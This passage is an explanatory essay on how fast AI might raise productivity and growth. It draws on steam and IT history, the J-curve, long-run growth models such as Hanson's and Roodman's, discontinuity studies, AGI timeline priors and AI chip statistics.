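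The early figures are so small because the contribution from installing more engines, or more computers, depends on their share of national income as well as on how fast their number grows. A technology can therefore spread quickly for a long time before it adds much to overall growth. Horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, but the engines earned only about 0.1% of national income, so they added 0.004 percentage points a year. Between 1870 and 1910 it grew by 3.9% a year, but the engines' share had risen to 2.2%, so their contribution was over twenty times larger.

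Steam's economic contribution stayed small for decades because steam was not much better than water power. Water wheels still supplied as much power as steam engines in 1830. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, after engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure boilers that needed far less coal. Even then, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming hardly used any. About two-thirds of steam's contribution at its peak came from railways, which barely existed before 1830.

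Together, these estimates imply that steam raised British output per worker by about 22% between 1830 and 1910, a small gain for the technology that most people associate with the Industrial Revolution. The estimate is probably too low, because the method leaves out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories and cities that cheap power made possible. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850 but may have been much more important afterwards, so including them would increase steam's estimated contribution without making it earlier.

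### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By then American firms had been buying computers for over thirty years, but productivity growth was slow. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

David argued in 1990 that computers needed more time to pay off. The microprocessor was then about twenty years old, and twenty years after the first power stations opened, electricity drove under 5% of factory machinery. The productivity surge that started around 1995 made his argument look like a very good prediction, although the surge faded within a decade.

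A different answer is that computers' contribution was visible in the productivity statistics all along. In the figures Crafts uses to compare IT with steam, US output per hour grew by 1.36% a year from 1974 to 1990, and making and using IT accounted for 0.68 percentage points of that. So half of productivity growth came from IT in the period Solow was complaining about. The total was still disappointing because growth from everything else had become so weak.

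By this measure, IT was already contributing more to growth than steam ever had. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody did for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to IT's figure. Without the adjustment, IT's contribution would be about 0.5 points, still above steam's highest. Crafts had already suggested in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) that the real puzzle was why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

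### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes a lot of staff time, and official statistics mostly don't count the result as an asset. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) showed that this omission makes productivity look too low while firms are adapting to a new technology and too high later.

Suppose a firm has 100 staff, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new technology. Then they go back to making goods, and the new methods raise the firm's output by 6%.

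| Year | Staff making goods | Staff redesigning the work | Output that statisticians count | Measured output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 and after | 100 | 0 | 106 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, stays there for a year, and then jumps by nearly 18%. But the firm was no less productive in years 1 and 2. It made 90 units of goods and 10 units' worth of know-how each year, and the know-how wasn't counted in the statistics because the firm didn't sell it. The jump is also misleading, because the extra six units a year are a 30% return on the 20 units invested in know-how. A statistician who could see that investment would treat the six units as earnings on capital and find no growth in total factor productivity.

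For the whole economy, the error is roughly:

true growth in total factor productivity − measured growth = *i* × growth in unmeasured investment − *k* × growth in unmeasured capital

Here *i* is unmeasured investment as a share of output, and *k* is the share of income that the resulting capital earns. Early on, investment is growing fast and there is little capital, so true growth is higher than measured growth. Later the capital keeps growing while new investment levels off, and measured growth exceeds true growth. A graph of measured growth minus true growth therefore looks roughly like a J, dipping below zero before rising above it.

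Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this to US data on research, software and computer hardware. They found that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction to the level is substantial, but the gap widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Hidden investment therefore can't explain most of the slowdown after 2004, when growth in output per hour fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

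The estimates also depend on the stock market, because the researchers infer hidden capital from firms whose shares are worth more than their recorded assets would explain. If investors are too optimistic about a technology, the method will count know-how that doesn't exist. This is a serious problem for applying it to AI during an investment boom. In 2018 the researchers thought AI's effect on the statistics was still small but growing.

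US private investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which compares AI with electricity and the personal computer. This doesn't establish that a J-curve is under way. Official statistics count spending on chips and buildings, but the J-curve depends on the reorganisation they leave out. Forecasters would see weak productivity growth if firms were reorganising around AI, but also if AI wasn't much use to those firms.

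### Have the delays become shorter?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) examines how quickly 15 technologies, including railways, electricity and personal computers, spread across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention, and this acceleration began long before computers.

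The 45-year average is a weaker guide to AI than it seems, because it includes many poor countries and measures when a technology arrives, not when it pays off. AI's delay on that measure is close to zero, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT within months of its release. But faster arrival doesn't seem to guarantee heavy use. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them.

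The delay may be getting shorter. It was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. For computers it was about 25, counting from the first microprocessor in 1971 to the productivity surge of the mid-1990s. Kishtainy takes this as a sign that societies have become better at using new technologies, and expects AI to raise productivity sooner than its predecessors did. But three cases are very few, and the trend depends on the starting dates chosen. Counting from the first commercial computers in 1951, the delay was about 44 years, slightly longer than for electricity.

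How fast AI seems to have spread also depends on when the count starts. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2025) calls its adoption speed unprecedented, because AI reached in two years a level of use that the internet took about five years to reach. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* starts earlier, in 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the current wave of AI. ChatGPT came ten years later, the same gap as between the microprocessor and the IBM PC. The paper concludes that AI has spread through workplaces quickly, but not without precedent.

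### The case for another slow payoff

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI, like these earlier technologies, to take decades to transform society. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the slow change they forecast could still reach level 8 on Silver's scale. They expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities keep improving rapidly, because progress has to pass through four stages, each with its own limits. Narayanan sets out these stages in the slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*.

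Herding limits the first stage, invention. Researchers concentrate on whichever approach is most successful at the time, so they may be slow to find a better one when the current one stops producing progress.

Next, developers have to turn a model into a product. A model that usually gets the right answer may still fail too often for the job. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a system can practice law, because a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan also argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work, which would make invention depend on adoption. Self-driving cars took decades partly because their developers had to discover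 rare situations on actual roads.

Then people have to learn to use the product. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users on any given day were using its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, almost a year after their release. But use of these models rose dramatically as soon as OpenAI released GPT-5, because the software began choosing the model for users, who no longer had to learn to do it themselves.

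Finally, organisations and laws have to change. This part most resembles factory electrification. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone involved can see the problems delays cause. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up work that wasn't slowing anything down, because earlier software had already automated the easy parts. In law, faster drafting can just lead both sides to file more documents.

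The last of these limits, liability, is by far the strongest, because a better or cheaper model can't change who is liable for a patient's death. Herding is a guess about how researchers behave, and developers can improve reliability, as the history of self-driving cars shows.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. When the *AI 2027* team asks what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025, and they decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045. Because they make so few dated predictions, their forecast will be hard to prove wrong for some time.

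### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The main reply is that AI might be able to redesign a factory, which electricity couldn't do. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, describe the position that a very capable system could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job, and solve many of the problems that hold up its own deployment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that such systems would join a company like a remote employee. The company would then only have to give the system a login and some work, instead of reorganising itself as it would for a new machine. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff adds a feedback effect, in which automating some cognitive work speeds up the automation of the rest.

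Several causes of the earlier delays are weaker for AI. Engineers took decades to work out how to use electric motors, but AI could do much of the equivalent planning and programming itself. Most offices can run it on the computers they already have, so they don't need to wait for a building to wear out, as factories did with electricity. New firms can also start with AI and take customers from old ones, and a software company needs far less capital than a factory did.

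The reply works less well against legal and physical limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most software developers adopted coding assistants within one to four years of their release, but diagnostic systems that match doctors in research often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration into hospitals. Software firms needed few outside approvals. Small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise or money to install AI, so a system that could install itself would help them a great deal.

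Both enthusiasts and sceptics have used bad evidence about how fast people are adopting AI. Enthusiasts often cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that this figure measures how many people tried a much-publicised free website, not how many changed the way they work. They also note that it had only about 200 million users a year later, but growth then picked up, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

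The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote the best-known rebuttal, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. A central issue for him is whether AI systems will improve themselves, with each generation designing a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that self-improvement would not remove obstacles outside the technology. In a footnote, however, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement. That is a large concession, because the two sides disagree about whether AI will achieve it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) takes up many of Alexander's points with a further year of evidence. Its author also suspects that the original essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is true.

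### AI at work in 2026

If AI were already removing the obstacles to its own use, that use should be deepening quickly and the gains starting to appear in company accounts and national statistics. Four sets of American and business figures from 2026 provide a partial test.

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) had put the share of all firms at around 7%. Use has risen, but probably by less than these two numbers suggest, because in late 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods and services to AI used in any business function. The survey can show which industries are adopting AI first, but not how much work AI does, since a firm that drafts an occasional email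 with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around it.

In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. More people work with AI than the business figures suggest, partly because large firms employ so many of them and partly because staff often start before their employers do. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds that workers were also ahead of firms in adopting electricity and the personal computer. Daily use can mean anything from asking a single question to handing over most of a job, and Gallup's respondents can't reliably say how much more they get done.

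According to Narayanan's 2025 slides, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated that this would raise labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875%, which implies that people got 25% more done in the hours when they used it. Use has grown since then, and AI agents now do long tasks unattended, so counting the hours in which people use AI will increasingly miss work that it does.

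McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. This is some of the better evidence for a slow payoff, because the companies had more capable systems and another year to learn how to use them. But the figure includes effects of any size, so it would stay flat even if the same companies' gains had doubled. Real improvements can also fail to show up in profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. A company in the early part of a J-curve would have higher costs and few gains yet.

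The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that US output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is well above the average of about 1.5% for 2004 to 2012 but at the low end of the range for the previous two years, so it doesn't show that growth accelerated as AI use grew. Growth could still have accelerated, because first estimates can be far too low, as the one for 1996 was. Productivity growth also rises and falls with hiring and demand, which would make it hard to detect a contribution of the size that Narayanan calculated, under one percentage point even if it all arrived in a single year.

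## Does long-run history suggest that growth can jump again?

Researchers can't learn much about long-run growth from a few years of productivity data, so some have turned to the longest record available. World output was already growing before farming began, but far more slowly than it does now. The earliest doublings probably took thousands of years, while the most recent one took from 2000 to 2019. Since growth has sped up before, it might do so again. How likely that is depends on what caused the earlier increases and whether they came as a few separate jumps or one continuous acceleration.

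### Three growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks growth has come in jumps. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three "growth modes", each with its own constant doubling time, describe the record well. He added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, for comparison.

| Mode | Time to double | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
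|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | Unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | About 140 times |

On this account, a new growth mode starts as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy. Most such sectors slow down when they reach the limits of the economy around them. Very occasionally, one transforms the whole economy, and total growth rises to match the sector's rate.

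Hanson then assumed that the next speed-up would resemble the last three. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each speed-up gives an economy that doubles every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. There would be little warning, because in his illustration the new mode raises the world's growth rate by only about a twentieth in 2041, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

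His method gives much less information about when this would happen. World output grew nearly 500-fold during the hunting mode and about 200-fold during the farming mode. If the current mode ends after similar growth, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Measuring growth slightly differently gives 2067 or 2075, and using brain size as the guide gives 2072 or 2120. Hanson settled on "within the next century". In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he had suggested about fifty years and a doubling time of between one month and four years. In a later version of the paper, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

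Long-run history seems to suggest only weakly that growth can jump again. Hanson called two weeks a "remarkably precise estimate", but three cases can't support much precision. Even if every speed-up comes from the same unchanging distribution, as he assumed, the fourth has an even chance of falling outside the range of the first three. One of the three also compares an economy with the size of animals' brains, and excluding it leaves only two.

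The answer also depends on which curve Hanson fits. A simpler model with four modes matches the data almost as well as his preferred one, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It puts an extra mode between farming and industry, so some of its speed-ups are much smaller, and the next doubling time could be anything from a few weeks to four years. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. When Hanson fitted both models using only data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred one predicted 22-fold.

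The preferred model has also fit the data poorly since then. Its 6.3-year doubling time requires growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson's explanation was that the transition to industry was still under way. But output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and the next doubling took 19 years.

### Growth that rises with size

The other possibility is that growth has been accelerating all along, because a larger economy grows faster. The simplest equation for this is:

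dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is world output, t is time, *a* sets the overall pace, and *b* measures how strongly the level of output affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If *b* is above zero, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before.

Take *b* = 1 and an economy that is growing at 2.5% a year. It needs 20 years to double. Its growth rate is then 5%, so the next doubling takes 10 years, the one after that 5, and then 2.5. An endless series of doublings fits into 40 years, at which point output is infinite. In general:

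years until output is infinite = 1/(b × current growth rate)

The formula follows because, under this equation, Y^(−b) falls by the same amount every year. It must therefore reach zero at a definite date, and it can be zero only if Y is infinite.

The logic behind the equation is reasonable, even though nobody thinks output can be infinite. Using an idea doesn't use it up, so one person's discovery can benefit everybody. More people make more discoveries, discoveries raise output, and for most of history higher output allowed more children to survive.

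In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to world population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population is a little over 8 billion, and its growth rate has halved since peaking at 2.1% a year in 1968.

The most careful analysis of long-run output is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) by David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He added randomness to the growth equation using mathematics from financial option pricing, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable in the model.

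David Roodman estimated *b* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the previous one. The median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance of never reaching it was about 1 in 10^69. His colleague Tom Davidson reported in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model implies a 50% chance of explosive growth (30% a year or more) by 2043.

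Roodman also tried other data:

| Data | Estimate of *b* | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| The same, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| World output since 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
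| World population since 10,000 BCE | About 0.5 | 2175 |

The row that ends in 2000 is the most damaging to the forecast. Adding nineteen more years of data pushed the predicted explosion back by sixteen years, almost as fast as time passed. This happened because growth was too slow. By the formula above, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires growth of roughly 6.5% in 2019, but growth since 2000 had averaged about 3.7%. At that rate, with the same *b*, the date would be about 2068.

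Roodman reports this problem himself in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plain-language account. He fitted the model to the data before each date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution looks like a break from the earlier pattern. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the predictions. The model did much worse when fitted to output per person, with its typical path reaching infinity by 6600 BCE.

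He doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast, because he thinks infinite output is a sign that the equation leaves something out, such as limits on natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed to nothing. He concludes that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and that the past two centuries may have made the world economy look steadier than it is.

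### Bad data, fewer births and steady growth

The ancient figures are poor, and some are little better than guesses. Ben Garfinkel, who studied premodern growth for *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), looked for the source of the population estimates that a classic paper by the economist Michael Kremer uses for 10,000 to 400 BCE. As far as he could tell, they all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman took his early population figures from the same reference work as Kremer, and he assumed most of the early income figures.

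Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological data and found almost no evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution. A single step up in the growth rate around that time fits the data at least as well. If he is right, no long-standing trend points towards another acceleration.

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that the loss of the ancient data matters less than it seems. He agreed that the estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are close to useless for this purpose, since a 50% error in the population of the year 1 is enough to distort the comparison. But the figures after 1500 are much better, and they show growth rising over centuries instead of switching from one constant rate to another. He also pointed out that a model with several separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust, so a good fit is less impressive.

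Roodman's test with raised and lowered figures doesn't really answer Garfinkel, because it moves all the ancient estimates in the same direction. Errors that differ from one millennium to the next could create an acceleration or hide one. Roodman gives better replies in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He argues that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size, which means *b* = 1, but any *b* above zero eventually leads to infinity. He also argues that if growth did come in jumps, there could be another. Holden Karnofsky raises the same possibility in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. Roodman still puts significant weight on all the jumps being in the past.

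Falling birth rates are a more serious objection, because they explain why the acceleration would have stopped. Higher output used to lead to more people, but in the past century or so people have become richer and had fewer children, which has broken the feedback between output and population. Scott Alexander made this argument in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, a post on Slate Star Codex. He showed that the world economy's doubling time had been falling along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century.

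Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses the same fact to argue that acceleration could return. For 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology could all grow as output grew. Growth stopped accelerating once extra output no longer increased labour. If AI can do the work of people, extra output could again increase the supply of labour, this time by building more computers. Economists use models of AI-driven growth to estimate how strong that effect would be.

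The steady growth of rich countries is also evidence against another jump. US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, through the arrival of railways, electricity, cars and computers. These data are among the best available, whereas the case for acceleration relies on some of the least reliable.

Roodman answers that economists can explain acceleration more easily than constant growth, which their standard models produce only by assuming it. Growth per person in the United States stayed much the same even as population growth, the most natural explanation for a constant rate, fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Davidson finds the steadiness less puzzling. In the models he considers most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so a country needs an ever-growing population just to keep growth constant. These models give no reason to expect faster growth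 after 1880, but they predict acceleration if higher output can again increase the number of people, or their equivalents.

That makes the long acceleration of growth compatible with its recent steadiness. It also makes history less useful as evidence, because the argument now depends on whether AI can substitute for people.

### Counting past jumps

Another approach is to list past technologies and count how many did what forecasters expect of AI. The best-known list is in *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar that argues that technological revolutions have driven the West's growth over the last 10,000 years. The list has 24 general-purpose technologies, starting with the domestication of plants and animals and including writing, iron, printing, the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

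Twenty-four technologies in 10,000 years is about one every four centuries. But seven of them date from the twentieth century (the car, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet and biotechnology), which is one every 14 years. A forecaster can choose between these two base rates, which differ by a factor of thirty. Some of the increase is probably real, and some may appear only because recent technologies seem more important to us than they will later. In a thousand years, for example, lean production, the method of running factories with very little stock that Toyota made famous, may not seem as important as writing.

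A new technology of this kind doesn't necessarily make growth jump, either. The same three economists argue in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2016) that such a technology can renew growth without causing a slowdown or a surge. Bekar and colleagues identify general-purpose technologies by their characteristics and uses, not by their effect on the whole economy, and they accept that some marginal cases will stay uncertain. On Hanson's account, growth changed mode only twice in the period that produced all 24 technologies. Most of them seem to have kept growth going instead of raising it to a new level. AI could easily be a general-purpose technology and still only sustain growth.

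*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a narrower project by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It looks for technologies that leapt ahead of an existing trend. The researchers collected candidates, found a measure for each (such as the height of the tallest structure), and worked out how many years of normal progress each new record represented. For example, if a measure that has been rising by 2 a year goes from 600 to 800 in 5 years, it has made 100 years of progress and is 95 years ahead of trend. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

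Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years' progress, 39 of them large. Many came from trends too irregular to trust. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and the paper describes each of them.

| Event | What it improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
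| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
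| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. That is an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to have one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, with big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the rate to 8%.

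The ten events also had very unequal consequences. Nuclear weapons changed world politics, while the *Great Eastern* lost money for years and nobody built a bigger ship for about four decades. The first Atlantic telegraph was a mixed success. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after roughly a month.

Some of the most important technologies are not among the jumps AI Impacts found. It found no jump of even ten years' progress in telecommunications performance between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes the rise of the internet. The internet reached level 8 on Silver's scale through steady improvement. AI Impacts also found no such jump in the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012, though it had only two years of earlier results to compare with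 AlexNet. These counts are relevant to whether AI's abilities will improve suddenly, but they are very little help in judging how much AI will matter.

### A forecast from seventy years of failure

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to estimate when AGI will arrive while ignoring almost everything known about AI. He treated each year since AI research began as a failed attempt to build AGI. The method goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow after seeing it rise many times.

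In its simplest form, the forecaster picks *p*, the chance of success in the very first year. This is like having already seen one success in 1/*p* imaginary attempts. After *n* real failures, the record stands at one success in 1/*p* + *n* attempts, so:

chance of success next year = 1/(1/p + n)

The usual starting point is 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. That makes *n* = 70 in 2026. With *p* = 1/300, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or 0.27%. The yearly chance falls slightly with each further failure, and the total chance over the 14 years to 2040 is 3.7%.

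The forecast then depends on *p*. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, which would have meant a 50% chance of AGI within a year of the workshop and 91% within ten. Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy, chose a range by considering comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and thought values below 1/3,000 or above 1/50 would be hard to defend.

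| *p* | By 2040, counting from 1956 | By 2050, counting from 1956 | By 2040, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 10.5% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| 1/100 | 7.7% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| 1/300 | 3.7% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The last column is for someone who thinks that serious attempts began only with AlexNet. The later start hardly matters if *p* is 1/1,000, but it matters a lot if *p* is 1/50, because 56 fewer failures is a large change compared with 50 imaginary attempts.

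Davidson also considered defining a trial by something other than a calendar year. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that two of his variations count researchers' working years and computing power instead. This can raise the forecast considerably, because both have grown. If research effort has risen by 10% a year since 1956 and continues to do so, the next 14 years will contain nearly three times as much of it as the past 70 did.

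Expecting success to come more easily can also lower the forecast. *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives an example in which the forecaster starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 1.6% with Laplace's *p* of 1/2, but 6.3% with a *p* of 1/100. The higher *p* gives a lower chance because decades of failure are stronger evidence that AGI is impossible if the forecaster expected it to be easy.

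The main weakness of this approach is that it deliberately ignores any progress short of AGI and counts only the years that have passed without it. With *p* at 1/300, the estimated chance of AGI in the following year fell from 0.30% in 1990 to 0.27% now, even though AI became vastly more capable in between. So 4% is a reasonable starting estimate for someone who knows only that people have been trying to build AGI since 1956, but knowing what current systems can do justifies moving a long way from it.

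### Why people read the same history both ways

These methods use overlapping facts but give very different answers because they put AI in different reference classes. The economy could come to double in weeks if AI is like the two great accelerations since the Stone Age, but growth will probably stay near its usual rate if AI is like the general-purpose technologies that rich countries have absorbed since 1820. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent stagnation should count for more.

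*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), by the computer engineer Masoud Makrehchi, compares AI with three precedents: nuclear technology for its risks, the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and fifty years of computing for the way it spreads. He stresses that no past transition was a true singularity, since institutions eventually adapted to all of them. That offers some reassurance about whether society can cope, but it hardly limits the scale of the change. Institutions also adapted to the Industrial Revolution, which was a change of the size that the larger forecasts predict.

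The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that this sort of dispute is mostly about history. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. They say the two camps differ on three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether technological progress tends to speed up, hold steady or stall.

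The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether technological progress will keep accelerating, even though much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis. Both accept that any single technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. Kurzweil thinks new technologies keep replacing old ones, so progress as a whole accelerates without a plateau. Modis thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve, and that the world is somewhere near the middle of it. The data so far fit both views, because the first half of an S-curve looks like exponential growth.

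Past forecasts give little reason to trust either side's curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but adoption in the United States has passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have more to prove, since they need favourable answers to all three questions. Part of their evidence is a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which suggests that progress should slow down. But Roodman shows that growth can keep accelerating while ideas get harder to find, if research resources grow fast enough. To offset the decline that Bloom and colleagues found, research effort has to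 grow by about 5.5% a year. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast for long, but the number of AI systems might.

The claim that the dispute is mainly about history goes too far, although it holds for anyone who extends a curve from 10,000 BCE. Their first question matters less to a growth forecast than they suggest, because a machine that does a researcher's job adds to output whether or not it counts as intelligent. The third question can't be answered without knowing about the machines. Growth accelerated for as long as extra output led to more people, who came up with more ideas. Whether computers can take over that role depends on what AI systems can do, what they cost to run, and how quickly their numbers can grow.

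## How fast could AI add to the world's supply of intelligence?

The number of AI systems that can run at once is growing much faster than any human workforce ever has. To turn that growth into an amount of cognitive work, analysts multiply four factors:

AI cognitive work = number of chips × work per chip × efficiency of the software × quality of the result

Chips are fairly easy to count, and engineers can measure how much work each one does. Software efficiency is harder to measure, and nobody has a good unit for quality.

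### The four factors

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

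A chip's raw arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how much work it does, because running a language model also involves constantly fetching data from memory and exchanging it with other chips. Newer chips have improved more at moving data than at arithmetic. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li introduced an index that accounts for both. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Computing power grew 2.6-fold, and chips better suited to the job account for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

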